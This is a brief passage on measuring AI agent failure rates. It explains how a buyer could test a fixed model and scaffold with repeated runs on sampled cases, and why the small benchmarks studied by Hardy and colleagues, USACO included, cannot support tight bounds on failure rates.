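For a particular product, the buyer could find out whether a level is measurable by fixing the model and scaffold, drawing cases at random from its own work, running each one several times, and checking whether the failure rate in one sample predicts the rate in the next. Hardy and colleagues rarely had repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task, so they couldn't separate chance variation between runs from other effects. The buyer would also need far more cases than most of these benchmarks contain. Even a perfect score on USACO, the largest of the nine, would only just support an upper limit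 of 1% on the failure rate.
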